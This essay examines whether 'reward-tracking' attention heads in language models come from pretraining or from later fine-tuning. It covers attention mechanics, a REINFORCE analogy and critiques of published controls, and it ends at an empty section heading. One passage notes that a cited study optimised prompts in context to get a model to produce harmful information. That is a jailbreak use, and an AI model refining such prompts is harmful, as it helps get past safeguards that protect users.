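# Pretraining as the source of reward-tracking attention heads in language models

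## What a reward-tracking head is and what is claimed about its origin

A reward-tracking head is an attention head (a small component of a language model) whose attention to earlier outputs in the prompt varies with the scores the prompt gives them. Two research groups reported such heads in 2025 and 2026, and both attributed them to pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. But all the models they examined had also gone through several later stages of training, so the heads could have originated in those stages instead.

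Such a head only has something to track when the prompt contains a scored context, meaning several earlier outputs for one task, each with a number that rates it. A short one looks like this:

```
Write a slogan for a bicycle repair shop.

text: We fix bikes.
score: 41

text: Your bike, back on the road by Friday.
score: 58

text: Flat today, rolling tomorrow.
score: 73

Generate a new slogan that achieves a higher score:
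```

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) uses a similar layout in its experiments, listing attempts from worst to best and then requesting a better one. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) puts the word "Reward" before each number and keeps adding attempts until the model's context window is full.

### Inside an attention head

A model takes in the prompt as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 entries for Qwen3, the family of open models in which Song and colleagues looked for reward-tracking heads. Depending on the vocabulary, "73" may be one token or two. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that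 carry information from one token position to another. Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers with 64 heads each, or 4,096 heads in total.

Every head has its own learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The usual gloss is that the query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. To update position $t$, the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each available position $j$, scales the result, and converts the whole set into weights that add up to one:

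$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and "attention" from $t$ to $j$ is the weight $\alpha_{tj}$. The head averages the values using these weights. The layer then multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the vector at position $t$.

Suppose the model is about to write its fourth slogan, and one head gives the tokens 41, 58 and 73 scaled products of 1, 2 and 3, with everything else in the prompt far lower. The attention weights are then about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so about two-thirds of what the head passes on comes from the position of the best score. A head that shows this pattern over many prompts with many different scores is a reward-tracking head. Kaneko and Baldwin call such heads "score-specialized". Song and colleagues call them "reward-aware", and they also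 include heads that attend more to badly scored responses.

The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $t$. Because of this restriction, called causal masking, nothing later in the prompt can influence the vector at an earlier token. The words "Flat today, rolling tomorrow." come before their score, 73, so their vectors cannot depend on it. Only the vectors at the score token and later tokens can carry that information. A head that puts extra weight on the words of a highly scored attempt must therefore either find them indirectly or respond to something in the words themselves that correlates with a high score.

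The model's weights do not change while it works through the prompt, so if the fourth slogan is better than the first three, and not by luck, the improvement has to come from the text in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as solving problems from the context without additional training. In in-context reinforcement learning, the context holds earlier outputs with their scores, and the model does better over repeated attempts. However, Kwon and colleagues found that flipping, randomising or deleting the scores left the improvement almost unchanged.

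Single attention heads are known to take on recognisable jobs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, reports that heads in BERT, an early language model, picked out grammatical relations such as a verb's direct object with over 75% accuracy. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Flat today" has appeared in the prompt, an induction head makes "today" likelier after the next "Flat". These heads form during next-token training, at the same point as a sharp rise in in-context learning. It is natural to expect heads that respond to scores to form there too, though the analogy is loose because repeated phrases turn up in almost any document, and lists of rated attempts at one task are presumably much rarer.

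### The stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and a model described as "pretrained" may have gone through several of them. The stages are convenient to follow in the Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for the whole process with their paper, *Olmo 3*.

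Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly natural text from crawled sources. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct one more likely. Midtraining continues with the same objective on another 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many, from a much more selective mixture of code, mathematics and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and "thinking traces" (reasoning written out step by step) in this mixture to prepare the model for later stages. Training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on the model's size, completes the base model.

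Midtraining blurs the line between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase whose data is more specialised than general pretraining text, often with instruction-formatted material included. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe a bridging stage that builds up chosen abilities such as mathematics and coding. The Qwen3 report instead counts all of its roughly 36 trillion tokens as pretraining, including about 5 trillion from a "reasoning stage" with a larger share of science, code and synthetic data. The synthetic data that the Qwen team generated for the corpus includes question-answer pairs and instructions, so a Qwen3 base model has already seen a good deal of text that resembles fine-tuning data.

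Fine-tuning is all the training that comes after the base model. In supervised instruction tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but on example requests with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model rates them, and the ratings determine how the weights change. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, goes through these stages in that order. Qwen3's developers start with worked reasoning examples, then use reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, another round of supervised examples, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. Their smaller models learn from the larger ones instead, which is called distillation.

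Reinforcement learning does not necessarily teach a model to use scores in a prompt. The rating in that procedure is a training reward, which is used to update the weights and need not appear in the model's input as text. The 73 in the slogan prompt is part of the input text and does not change the weights. Experiments are needed to tell whether training with such rewards helps a model use scores in its prompt.

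### What the two groups claim

*Reward Is Enough*, which Song and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, treats the claim about origin as a working assumption. They fill the prompt with old attempts and rewards on the hypothesis that a "pretrained LLM already has the ICRL ability", where ICRL stands for in-context reinforcement learning. They test whether responses improve, and in a separate analysis they find heads in Qwen3-32B whose attention correlates with reward. Neither part compares a model before and after fine-tuning. They suggest future work on training-time interventions that might enhance the ability.

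Kaneko and Baldwin make a stronger claim. They prove that a transformer could weight earlier outputs by their scores, look for heads in released models that behave this way, and conclude that models learned "functionally similar" mechanisms "through pretraining". They also write that the structure "emerges naturally in pretrained models". But all five open models in their study are fine-tuned releases: two Llama 3 Instruct models, two Olmo 3 Think models and one Qwen3 Instruct model. They use "the base model" to mean the model without a scored context in the prompt, which can mislead because that model is also an Instruct or Think version.

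On a charitable reading, "pretrained" may just mean that the weights were learned in training, since the passage answers a worry that the proof relies on weights set by hand. For that purpose the stage of training makes no difference, and the evidence is relevant. But then the sentence is hardly a claim about origin, and "through pretraining" is stronger wording than the experiments can support. A direct check is possible for the two Olmo models, whose earlier checkpoints are public. Qwen3-32B is harder to check because, although the Qwen team reports benchmark results for a 32B base model, Ettinger and colleagues note that it has no released base version.

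The word "pretraining" can also mislead because, in research on in-context reinforcement learning outside language models, it usually means training on reinforcement-learning tasks. Song and colleagues use it in that sense in their background section. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes supervised pretraining, where a network imitates an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm, from reinforcement pretraining, where a more or less standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it to output good actions or value predictions. Both consist of training on tasks with rewards. Such a network can later use rewards in its context, but this is weak evidence about what a model could learn from web pages.

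Developers need to know where the heads come from to decide which stage of training to change or monitor. If pretraining on ordinary text produces them, new fine-tuning data cannot prevent them from forming, and monitoring has to start with the pretraining checkpoints. If fine-tuning produces them, developers can intervene in a much shorter stage, which took about nine days for Olmo 3 Think 32B, compared with 47 days for all the training before it.

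### Three readings of "arises from pretraining"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

The weakest reading is *presence*: the heads exist in the base model, before any fine-tuning. Measurements on a base model would settle it.

The *sufficiency* reading is that ordinary text is enough to form reward-tracking heads. Finding the heads in a base model does not establish this, because a base model that has been through midtraining has seen instructions and worked solutions, perhaps including graded ones. The heads might have formed because of a small, carefully chosen part of the data.

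The third reading is *continuity*, meaning that the heads in the base model are the same ones that produce the behaviour after fine-tuning. Continuity requires presence but does not follow from it.

In an imaginary model, head 5 of layer 20 already puts more attention on higher scores when pretraining ends. Later layers don't use its output, and the base model's fourth slogan is no better than its first. During preference training, a different head, head 12 of layer 27, starts to weight attempts by their scores, and later layers start to use its output. The fine-tuned model now improves from attempt to attempt. Switching off the layer-27 head removes this improvement, while switching off the layer-20 head has no effect. Someone who measured only attention would find reward-tracking heads both before and after fine-tuning, and would correctly report that they were present in the base model,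 even though the head responsible for the improvement only began tracking reward during fine-tuning.

An idle head of this sort is plausible because an internal preference can exist for a long time without showing in a model's output. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed in-context learning across training checkpoints and found that models started to favour the task-relevant tokens in a prompt over conflicting examples long before their accuracy rose above chance.

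Research on mathematical reasoning also offers a parallel for new heads appearing alongside old ones. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) mapped which heads were active on competition problems before and after fine-tuning. After distillation, about two-thirds of the original heads remained active, and a substantial number of others had become active too. During supervised tuning of a small Qwen model, about half of the additional heads had appeared by step 100, so the sheer volume of text in pretraining is a weak reason to credit it with creating a head. "New" here means newly active on those problems, so some of these heads may have served another function earlier. Their importance is also unclear. Switching off a handful in one distilled model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 30.0% to 26.6%, or roughly one problem out of thirty. In a larger model,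 the same kind of intervention raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

A claim of continuity between base and tuned models can also be partly true. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares individual neurons in base and instruction-tuned checkpoints on identical prompts to see which respond when another part of the network is ablated (disabled or replaced). All four neurons it plots respond in both checkpoints. Two neurons, however, have only a weak leaning in the base model but push firmly against the model's verdict after instruction tuning. If reward-tracking heads followed the same pattern, pretraining would have produced the heads, and fine-tuning would have produced much of what they do.

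## How attention can weight earlier outputs by their scores

An attention head can weight earlier outputs by their scores if its query-key products measure the score and its value vectors carry the output. Kaneko and Baldwin prove this is possible by constructing matrices that do it. Their proof uses a simplified prompt in which an output and its score share one token. In a real prompt they occupy separate tokens, usually with the score after the text, so a single head can no longer both measure the score and carry the output.

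### The construction

The proof represents each earlier output as a vector $y_i$ of $D$ numbers and appends its score $r_i$, so each example becomes a single token $e_i = (y_i, r_i)$. The token from which the model will generate has the same shape, $(h, 1)$, where $h$ is its current state and the 1 takes the place of a score.

The query and key matrices set every number to zero except the last one. Example $i$ then has the key $(0, \dots, 0, r_i)$, the generating token has the query $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$, and their dot product is the score:

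$$q \cdot k_i = r_i$$

The value matrix keeps $y_i$ and drops the score. For their main theorem, Kaneko and Baldwin use linear attention, which omits the softmax (the step that turns the products into weights adding up to one) and uses the products themselves as weights. A last matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, like a learning rate. The new state is

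$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i$$

Any other nonzero number could replace the 1 in the query, since $\eta$ can be rescaled to compensate. A negative number would reverse the weighting, so the head would favour badly scored outputs, as some of the heads that Song and colleagues report do.

Language models use softmax attention, and a second theorem covers that case. The products are still the scores, but the weights become exponential:

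$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}\, y_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ comes from the scaling factor inside attention. The lower it is, the more of the weight goes to the best score.

Suppose three earlier outputs have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with $\eta = 1$. The weighted sum is (1.0, 1.3), and dividing by three gives a shift of (0.33, 0.43). Centring the scores by subtracting their mean, 0.5, changes them to −0.3, 0 and 0.3 and reduces the shift to (0, 0.10).

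| Weighting | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | Weight on (1, 1) | Shift in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 | (0.33, 0.43) |
| Centred scores | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | (0, 0.10) |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | (0.68, 0.76) |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | (0.95, 1.00) |

With raw scores, even the worst output pulls the state towards itself because its score is positive. Centring the scores makes that score negative, so the state moves away from that output instead.

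The scale of the scores also matters. Writing 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as 20, 50 and 80 has the same effect on the softmax weights as dividing the temperature by 100, so at temperature 1 nearly all the weight would go to the highest-scoring output. Heads in real models may well respond to a score's relative standing instead of its literal value. Kaneko and Baldwin found almost the same rank correlation between score and attention for decimals (0.45) as for percentages (0.44). But rank correlation doesn't measure how concentrated the weights are, so this result doesn't establish whether heads respond that way.

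### The match to REINFORCE

REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It samples outputs, scores them, and changes the model's weights $\theta$ to make each output more likely in proportion to its score, usually after subtracting a baseline $b$ such as the mean score:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - b)\, g_i$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights, and $g_i$ is the gradient for output $y_i$, the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases that output's log-probability.

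No weights change while a model works through its prompt, so Kaneko and Baldwin take the gradient with respect to the state $h$ instead. They assume an output layer that gives each output a probability proportional to $\exp(h^\top W_{\text{out}}\, y)$. The direction that raises the log-probability of $y_i$ is then $W_{\text{out}}(y_i - \bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities. Centred scores add up to zero, so the $\bar{y}$ terms cancel and the REINFORCE step is

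$$\frac{\eta}{N}\, W_{\text{out}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar{r})\, y_i$$

If $W_{\text{out}}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this is exactly the attention update with centred scores. A real model has a learned output map, and the prompts in the experiments contain raw scores. Outside this special case, Kaneko and Baldwin therefore claim only a "structural analogy".

With raw scores, unlike centred ones, an update can favour one output even when all the outputs score the same. If the three outputs above are the only possible ones and $h = 0$ at the start, each has a probability of 33%. The raw-score update raises the probability of (1, 1), the best output, to 42%. If all three outputs had scored 0.5, the update would still have raised it to 41%, because the vector for (1, 1) overlaps with both of the others. REINFORCE would have changed nothing in that case. To show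 that a model responds to scores, an experiment therefore has to change the scores while keeping the outputs fixed.

Softmax attention comes closer to centring than linear attention does. When the scores differ little relative to the temperature, each weight is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{N\tau}$$

so the update is a plain average of the outputs plus a centred-score term. At temperature 1, the example's softmax shift exceeds the plain average of (0.67, 0.67) by about (0.01, 0.09), close to the centred shift of (0, 0.10). The plain average is still there, though, and it pulls the state towards all the earlier outputs regardless of their scores.

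A further theorem limits how far one update can move the model's output probabilities. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Lambda\, (\eta\, r_{\max}\, y_{\max})^2$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute score, $y_{\max}$ is the length of the longest output vector, and $\Lambda$ is the greatest curvature of the output layer along the path of the update. For the raw-score example, the limit is about 0.21 and the actual divergence is about 0.02. Putting the scores on a 100-point scale while keeping $\eta$ fixed would raise the limit by a factor of 10,000. Kaneko and Baldwin compare the result to a trust region, the cap that some reinforcement-learning algorithms place on each update, but do not claim that models optimize for such a cap.

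### What an existence proof leaves open

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. Training adjusts random initial weights to reduce a loss on particular data, and the proof uses neither the data nor the loss. Kaneko and Baldwin acknowledge this and say they do not expect trained models to contain these exact matrices. The proof does rule out the objection that attention cannot weight by score, and it gives researchers a pattern to look for.

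Kaneko and Baldwin's approach follows that of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), who also tested whether training finds their construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They designed a linear attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent on a regression problem, then trained such a layer from scratch on randomly generated problems, mostly with ten examples each. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as the designed one. After a correction for scale, averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. Kaneko and Baldwin report no comparable experiment, which would train a small model on scored contexts and check whether its weights approach the construction.

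Even that kind of evidence would leave much unexplained about large language models. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* argues that von Oswald's group studied small models, usually with one layer, on toy regression problems, and that this explains little about models like GPT. Von Oswald and colleagues also expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

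Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the theory further in *Beyond Linear Attention*. They construct a softmax transformer that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, and prove that no other weights achieve a lower pretraining loss. But that loss is computed on reinforcement-learning tasks rather than ordinary text, and the input already puts each state and its reward in the same column.

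Their construction uses rewards without any reward-tracking head. Its attention weights depend only on how similar two states are, and the value carries the reward. Changing every reward in the prompt would change the answer but not the attention pattern. A search for heads whose attention follows the scores would miss a mechanism like this, so a model with no such heads could still be using scores.

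### Separate tokens and the causal order

In the slogan prompt from the previous section, "Flat today, rolling tomorrow." spans several tokens, and its score, 73, comes after them. No single token contains both the output $y$ and the score $r$, so the model has to combine them at one position before the construction can work.

Von Oswald and colleagues had a similar problem when they put the input and answer of each regression example in separate tokens. They proved that one extra attention layer could merge the two, then trained a two-layer model. It eventually performed as well as one step of gradient descent, not two, which is consistent with the first layer being used for copying. Training took about ten times longer, varied widely between random seeds, and succeeded only when the first layer used softmax, so separating the input and answer made the computation harder to learn even in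 a toy problem.

In its first layer, that model also copied information from each token to the one before it, which causal masking prevents in a language model. Therefore, if a language model's head attends to the words of an attempt according to the score that follows them, that dependence must come from the query or from the way attention divides a fixed total among all positions.

The words can, however, reflect the scores of *earlier* attempts. In the worst-to-best order that Kaneko and Baldwin use, the score just before an attempt is a good predictor of the attempt's own score. In the slogan prompt, 58 comes just before the slogan that earned 73. A head could use that 58, or favour later positions, and appear to track the right score. Shuffling the scores among the attempts removes this correlation.

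The problem is less severe in some prompts. For the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, Song and colleagues put a reward after each step of the solution, so the words of step two can carry information about the reward for step one. In their creative-writing task, the only reward comes after the whole response.

Theoretical constructions for in-context reinforcement learning also need extra components when rewards have their own tokens. One part of the construction in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) only moves a reward to a later position. An attention layer adds a scaled-down copy of the reward to the vector two positions later, and a second layer restores the reward's original size.

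A language model can do this sort of merging as long as information moves forwards through the text. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) found that training on next-token prediction reliably produced "token binding" in the first layers, where each position attends to itself and the one before it. Induction heads, which are also two-step circuits, start with the same operation. Binding a score to an output is harder than binding adjacent tokens, because the score has to connect with a whole passage, across a label such as "score:".

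### Two circuits that respect the order

One possible circuit first combines each output with its score. In an early layer, a head at the position of the score 73 attends back to the slogan and copies a summary of it. The vector at that position then contains both the score and information about the output, roughly like the combined token $(y, r)$ that the theorem assumes. In a later layer, a head at the generating position weights the score tokens by their scores and collects the summaries.

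Language models appear to do something similar with labelled examples. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) found that when a prompt pairs texts with category labels, the label words collect information from the examples in shallow layers, and deep layers then extract it to make the prediction. In two GPT-style models, attention to the label words in deep layers was strongly associated with the model's answer (AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

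But a score token has to carry more information for improvement than a label token does for classification. To classify a text, the model only has to reproduce one of the labels in the prompt, but to write a better slogan it needs information about what was good about the earlier one. All of that has to fit in the vectors at one or two score tokens. Those vectors could probably hold a summary of a slogan's tone or topic, but this approach seems less promising for a page of mathematical reasoning.

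Alternatively, the model can first find the best attempt and then look up its words. A head at the generating position compares the score tokens and copies an address from the best one, such as "third attempt". A later head uses that address in its query and attends to the words of the third attempt. This works under causal masking because those words need to carry only their attempt number, not their score, and the number depends only on what came before them.

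The lookup can draw on several attempts at once. If the first head gives the three scores weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the generating position receives a mixture of three addresses, mostly the third. The later head can then attend to all three attempts, with the most attention on the third and the least on the first.

Song and colleagues kept the responses in a prompt fixed, randomly labelled each with a reward of 1 or 10, and measured how attention to the words of each response changed compared with a prompt where every reward was 1. In many heads, attention changed with the labels. Since neither the words nor their keys could depend on a response's own label, the lookup circuit is a natural explanation.

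The correlation between reward and attention in some of those heads may have a more mundane explanation. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends strongly to the token "10" has less attention left for the words in the prompt. With five responses per prompt, a response labelled 10 is more likely to be in a prompt with many tens, where attention to all the words is lower. This would produce a negative correlation between reward and attention even if the head never distinguished one response from another. A head that attends strongly to the token "1" would show a positive correlation for the same reason. The effect multiplies attention to every response in a prompt by the same factor, so comparing proportional changes within each prompt would remove it.

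Measuring attention at the score tokens does not separate the circuits either. Kaneko and Baldwin's Score Extraction Index, which correlates query-key products at those tokens with the scores, could be high in both. The head collects a summary of the text from those tokens in the gathering circuit and an address in the lookup circuit. Researchers could tell the circuits apart by blocking attention. Blocking it from each score token to its own text should disable gathering, while blocking it from the generating position to the text should disable lookup.

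### Putting the score before the text

Putting the score before the output is a simpler test that needs no access to the model's internals. If "score: 73" comes before "Flat today, rolling tomorrow.", the gathering circuit fails in its original form, because the score token cannot attend to a slogan that comes later. But the slogan's tokens can attend back to the score token and copy the score. Their keys can then hold $r$ while their values hold the content, and a later head can apply the construction to them directly. This still takes two steps, but the model no longer has to compress the whole output into the score token.

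A model that relies on gathering should therefore behave differently when the score comes first, and its score-dependent attention should move from the numbers to the words. A model that relies on lookup should change much less, provided it can still match each number to its attempt. Kaneko and Baldwin compared five ways of writing the score, including fractions and words, but none of these changes its position.

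The attempts in such a test must not run from worst to best. A gathering head might still attach each score to the text before it, which now belongs to the previous attempt. In a sorted list this mistake would be hard to notice, because later attempts would still receive higher scores than earlier ones. If the scores instead run 73, 41, 58, the head would attach 41 to the slogan that earned 73, and 58 to the slogan that earned 41. The model would then favour the worst slogan of the three.

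## The evidence for reward-tracking heads in released models

Two experiments suggest that released models contain reward-tracking heads. Kaneko and Baldwin found heads in five models whose query-key products rise with the scores in the prompt, and weakening those heads also weakened the link between scores and output probabilities. Song and colleagues found that changing only the reward labels shifted the attention of hundreds of heads in Qwen3-32B. So some heads very probably respond to scores. The evidence that they rank outputs by score is weaker, mostly because Kaneko and Baldwin listed their examples from worst to best, which makes a head that favours later examples look much like one that responds to the scores.

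### The Score Extraction Index

Kaneko and Baldwin had each model write eight outputs for a task, scored them, and put them back into the prompt with their scores. The outputs were themselves prompts. A good prompt improved performance at reading comprehension or mathematics in two of the four tasks, and got a model to produce harmful information in the other two.

For each head, they took the key at every example's score token and the query at the position where the model starts to write. The Score Extraction Index (SEI) is the rank correlation between the query-key products and the scores:

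$$\text{SEI} = \rho\left(\{q \cdot k_i\}_{i=1}^{N},\ \{r_i\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which replaces the values in each set with their ranks before comparing them. It is 1 if the two sets have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. In the slogan prompt, a head with products of 1, 2 and 3 for the scores 41, 58 and 73 has an SEI of 1. A head with products of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.2 puts the last two in the wrong order, so its SEI is 0.5.

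Kaneko and Baldwin treat an SEI above 0.6 as high.

| Model | Mean SEI | Highest SEI | Heads above 0.6 | Layers with the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.18 | 0.72 | 12 of 256 (4.7%) | 24–28 of 32 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.21 | 0.79 | 31 of 640 (4.8%) | 62–72 of 80 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.16 | 0.68 | 9 of 256 (3.5%) | 21–26 of 32 |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 22 of 512 (4.3%) | 48–56 of 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.15 | 0.65 | 7 of 144 (4.9%) | 27–32 of 36 |

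The SEI does not measure how much attention the scores receive. Suppose a head has scaled products of 1, 2 and 3 at the three scores and 12 at the first token of the prompt. Its SEI is 1, yet the three scores together get about 0.02% of its attention.

Kaneko and Baldwin also measured attention weights directly, by averaging the attention from newly written tokens to the words of each earlier output. Across all heads and layers, the correlation between this attention and the scores ranged from 0.29 in Qwen3-4B to 0.43 in Llama3-70B. The highest single-layer correlation in each model ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. Each output's words come before its score, so a head can only produce this correlation indirectly.

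In the Olmo models, some of this correlation could come from the architecture. Ettinger and colleagues restricted three out of every four layers to a sliding window, so each token can attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. If a scored context is longer than that, its last tokens cannot attend to the earliest examples in those layers, and in an ascending list those examples are the worst. However, eight short prompts would probably fit inside the window.

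### Examples in ascending order

When the examples are sorted by score, a rank correlation cannot separate the effect of score from that of position. A head that ignores the numbers but has larger products for later score tokens would have an SEI of 1 on eight examples scored 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes heads that do follow position alone, always attending exactly one position back. A smoother preference for recent tokens would be enough to give a head a high SEI. If such a preference were common, it would also explain why the mean SEI is above zero in every model.

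Kaneko and Baldwin control for this by shuffling the scores while keeping the examples fixed. The mean SEI of the high-SEI heads fell to 0.03, and they conclude that these heads track score values rather than position. Whether that follows depends on which scores they correlated with the products.

Suppose the shuffle relabels the eight examples 30, 80, 10, 60, 20, 70, 40 and 50. The products of the position head still rise from the first example to the last. The squared differences between the examples' positions and the ranks of their new labels add up to 76, so the correlation with the new labels is

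$$1 - \frac{6 \times 76}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} = 0.10$$

Averaged over many random shuffles, the SEI of a head that doesn't read the scores would be zero. A head that does read them would follow the new labels, and its SEI would stay at 1. If the products are instead correlated with the original scores, the head that reads the scores would average zero and the other would stay at 1.

| Scores compared with the products | Position head | Score-reading head |
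|---|---|---|
| Original scores, before shuffling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Displayed scores, after shuffling | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Original scores, after shuffling | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Kaneko and Baldwin do not say whether they used the displayed scores or the original ones. Their formula defines $r_i$ as the scores in the prompt, which suggests they used the displayed ones. If so, the fall to 0.03 is what we would expect from position heads, and the control counts against their conclusion. The conclusion makes sense only if they used the original scores and did not sort the examples again after relabelling them. If they did sort them again, a position head would also stop tracking the original scores.

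Another of their controls makes the favourable reading more plausible. When they removed the scores from the prompt on the reading-comprehension task, the correlation between attention and the scores was 0.04, compared with 0.45 when the prompt showed them as decimals. If the examples stayed in ascending order, a general preference for recent text should still have produced a correlation. However, Kaneko and Baldwin do not say whether the order stayed the same, and they average the measurement over all heads. Removing the scores would also have removed the target of a head that attends to the most recent *number*. The control is still the best evidence in their study that attention depends on the scores themselves.

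How they computed the products also matters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen3 models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The attention weights come from the rotated vectors. Products of the unrotated vectors would miss much of a head's preference for recent tokens, so position would be a less likely explanation for a high SEI. Kaneko and Baldwin do not say which vectors they used.

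### Regression and probes

Kaneko and Baldwin also tried to separate score from position statistically. For each head, they fitted the equation

$$\alpha_i = \beta_0 + \beta_r r_i + \beta_p p_i + \beta_s s_i + \epsilon$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention to example $i$, $p_i$ is its position, and $s_i$ is its similarity to the query. Their Score Dominance Ratio divides the size of $\beta_r$ by the size of the largest of the three coefficients, so it equals 1 whenever the score has the largest coefficient. The ratio was 0.79 to 0.89 for high-SEI heads, depending on the model, and 0.27 to 0.35 for all heads. Score, position and similarity together explained 65% to 78% of the variation in attention.

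A sorted list makes it difficult to separate the effect of score from the effect of position. If the scores are 10, 20, 30 and so on, each score is ten times its position in the list, so attention that rises by 0.02 per place fits the data exactly as well as attention that rises by 0.002 per point of score. Kaneko and Baldwin fitted the equation across all their prompts, which helps because the third example might score 30 in one prompt and 60 in another.

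The ratio also depends on units. If the same scores run from 0.1 to 0.8, the same attention pattern needs a score coefficient of 0.2 or a position coefficient of 0.02, so the units alone favor the score by a factor of ten. Putting all the variables on a common scale would fix this, but Kaneko and Baldwin don't mention doing so. Units alone cannot explain why the high-SEI heads differ from the rest, since the same units apply to every head. The regression therefore does identify something distinctive about these heads, though it leaves some doubt about what that is.

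They then trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Each probe predicted the score from the vector at the score token. They used 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. The probes explained 10% to 15% of the variance in the scores in the first third of the layers and 74% to 84% in the last third. The best layer in each model reached 85% to 92%.

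The low probe results in early layers are odd, because the input contains the number. One possible reason is that some vocabularies split 73 into 7 and 3, and the vector at the 3 cannot reflect the whole number until a head has brought in the 7. Some of the later rise might then come from ordinary number reading, which a model needs for any text containing numbers. If the examples are sorted by score, a probe can also predict the score partly from an example's position. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that token, but not that any head uses it.

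### Turning the heads up and down

In their most persuasive experiment, Kaneko and Baldwin intervened on the high-SEI heads, multiplying their output by 1.5 or 0.5, and measured how the score-probability correlation changed. To compute this correlation, they took the log-probability of each earlier output with the scored context in the prompt, subtracted its log-probability without that context, and correlated the differences with the scores.

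Amplifying the high-SEI heads raised the correlation by 15% to 23%, and halving their output cut it by 31% to 42%. The same changes to randomly selected heads from a matching spread of layers moved it by less than 5%. If these are relative changes, halving the output of the high-SEI heads would lower Llama3-8B's correlation on the reading-comprehension task from 0.58 to about 0.38.

So these heads matter much more to the behaviour than typical heads do. But the experiment does not establish that they read scores, because the outcome has the same sorting problem as the SEI. A model that tends to repeat recent text will raise the probability of the latest outputs most, and those have the highest scores. Halving the heads behind that tendency would reduce the correlation even if none of them read the scores, so randomly selected heads are a weak comparison. It would be better to compare these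 heads with others that favour recent text equally strongly, or to repeat the intervention on a list in random order.

Another of Kaneko and Baldwin's interventions is harder to reconcile with score reading. They set the vectors at the score tokens to zero, one layer at a time. This barely affected the score-probability correlation in early layers, and it did the most damage near the layer where attention correlated most strongly with the scores. But zeroing the whole vector should do the most damage in early layers, because it removes the number before later layers can use it. One explanation is that they removed only what a single layer contributes and left the number in place, although they write that they "zero out hidden representations", which sounds more like the whole vector. The other is that much of the correlation does not depend on the numbers.

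### Chance and the number of heads

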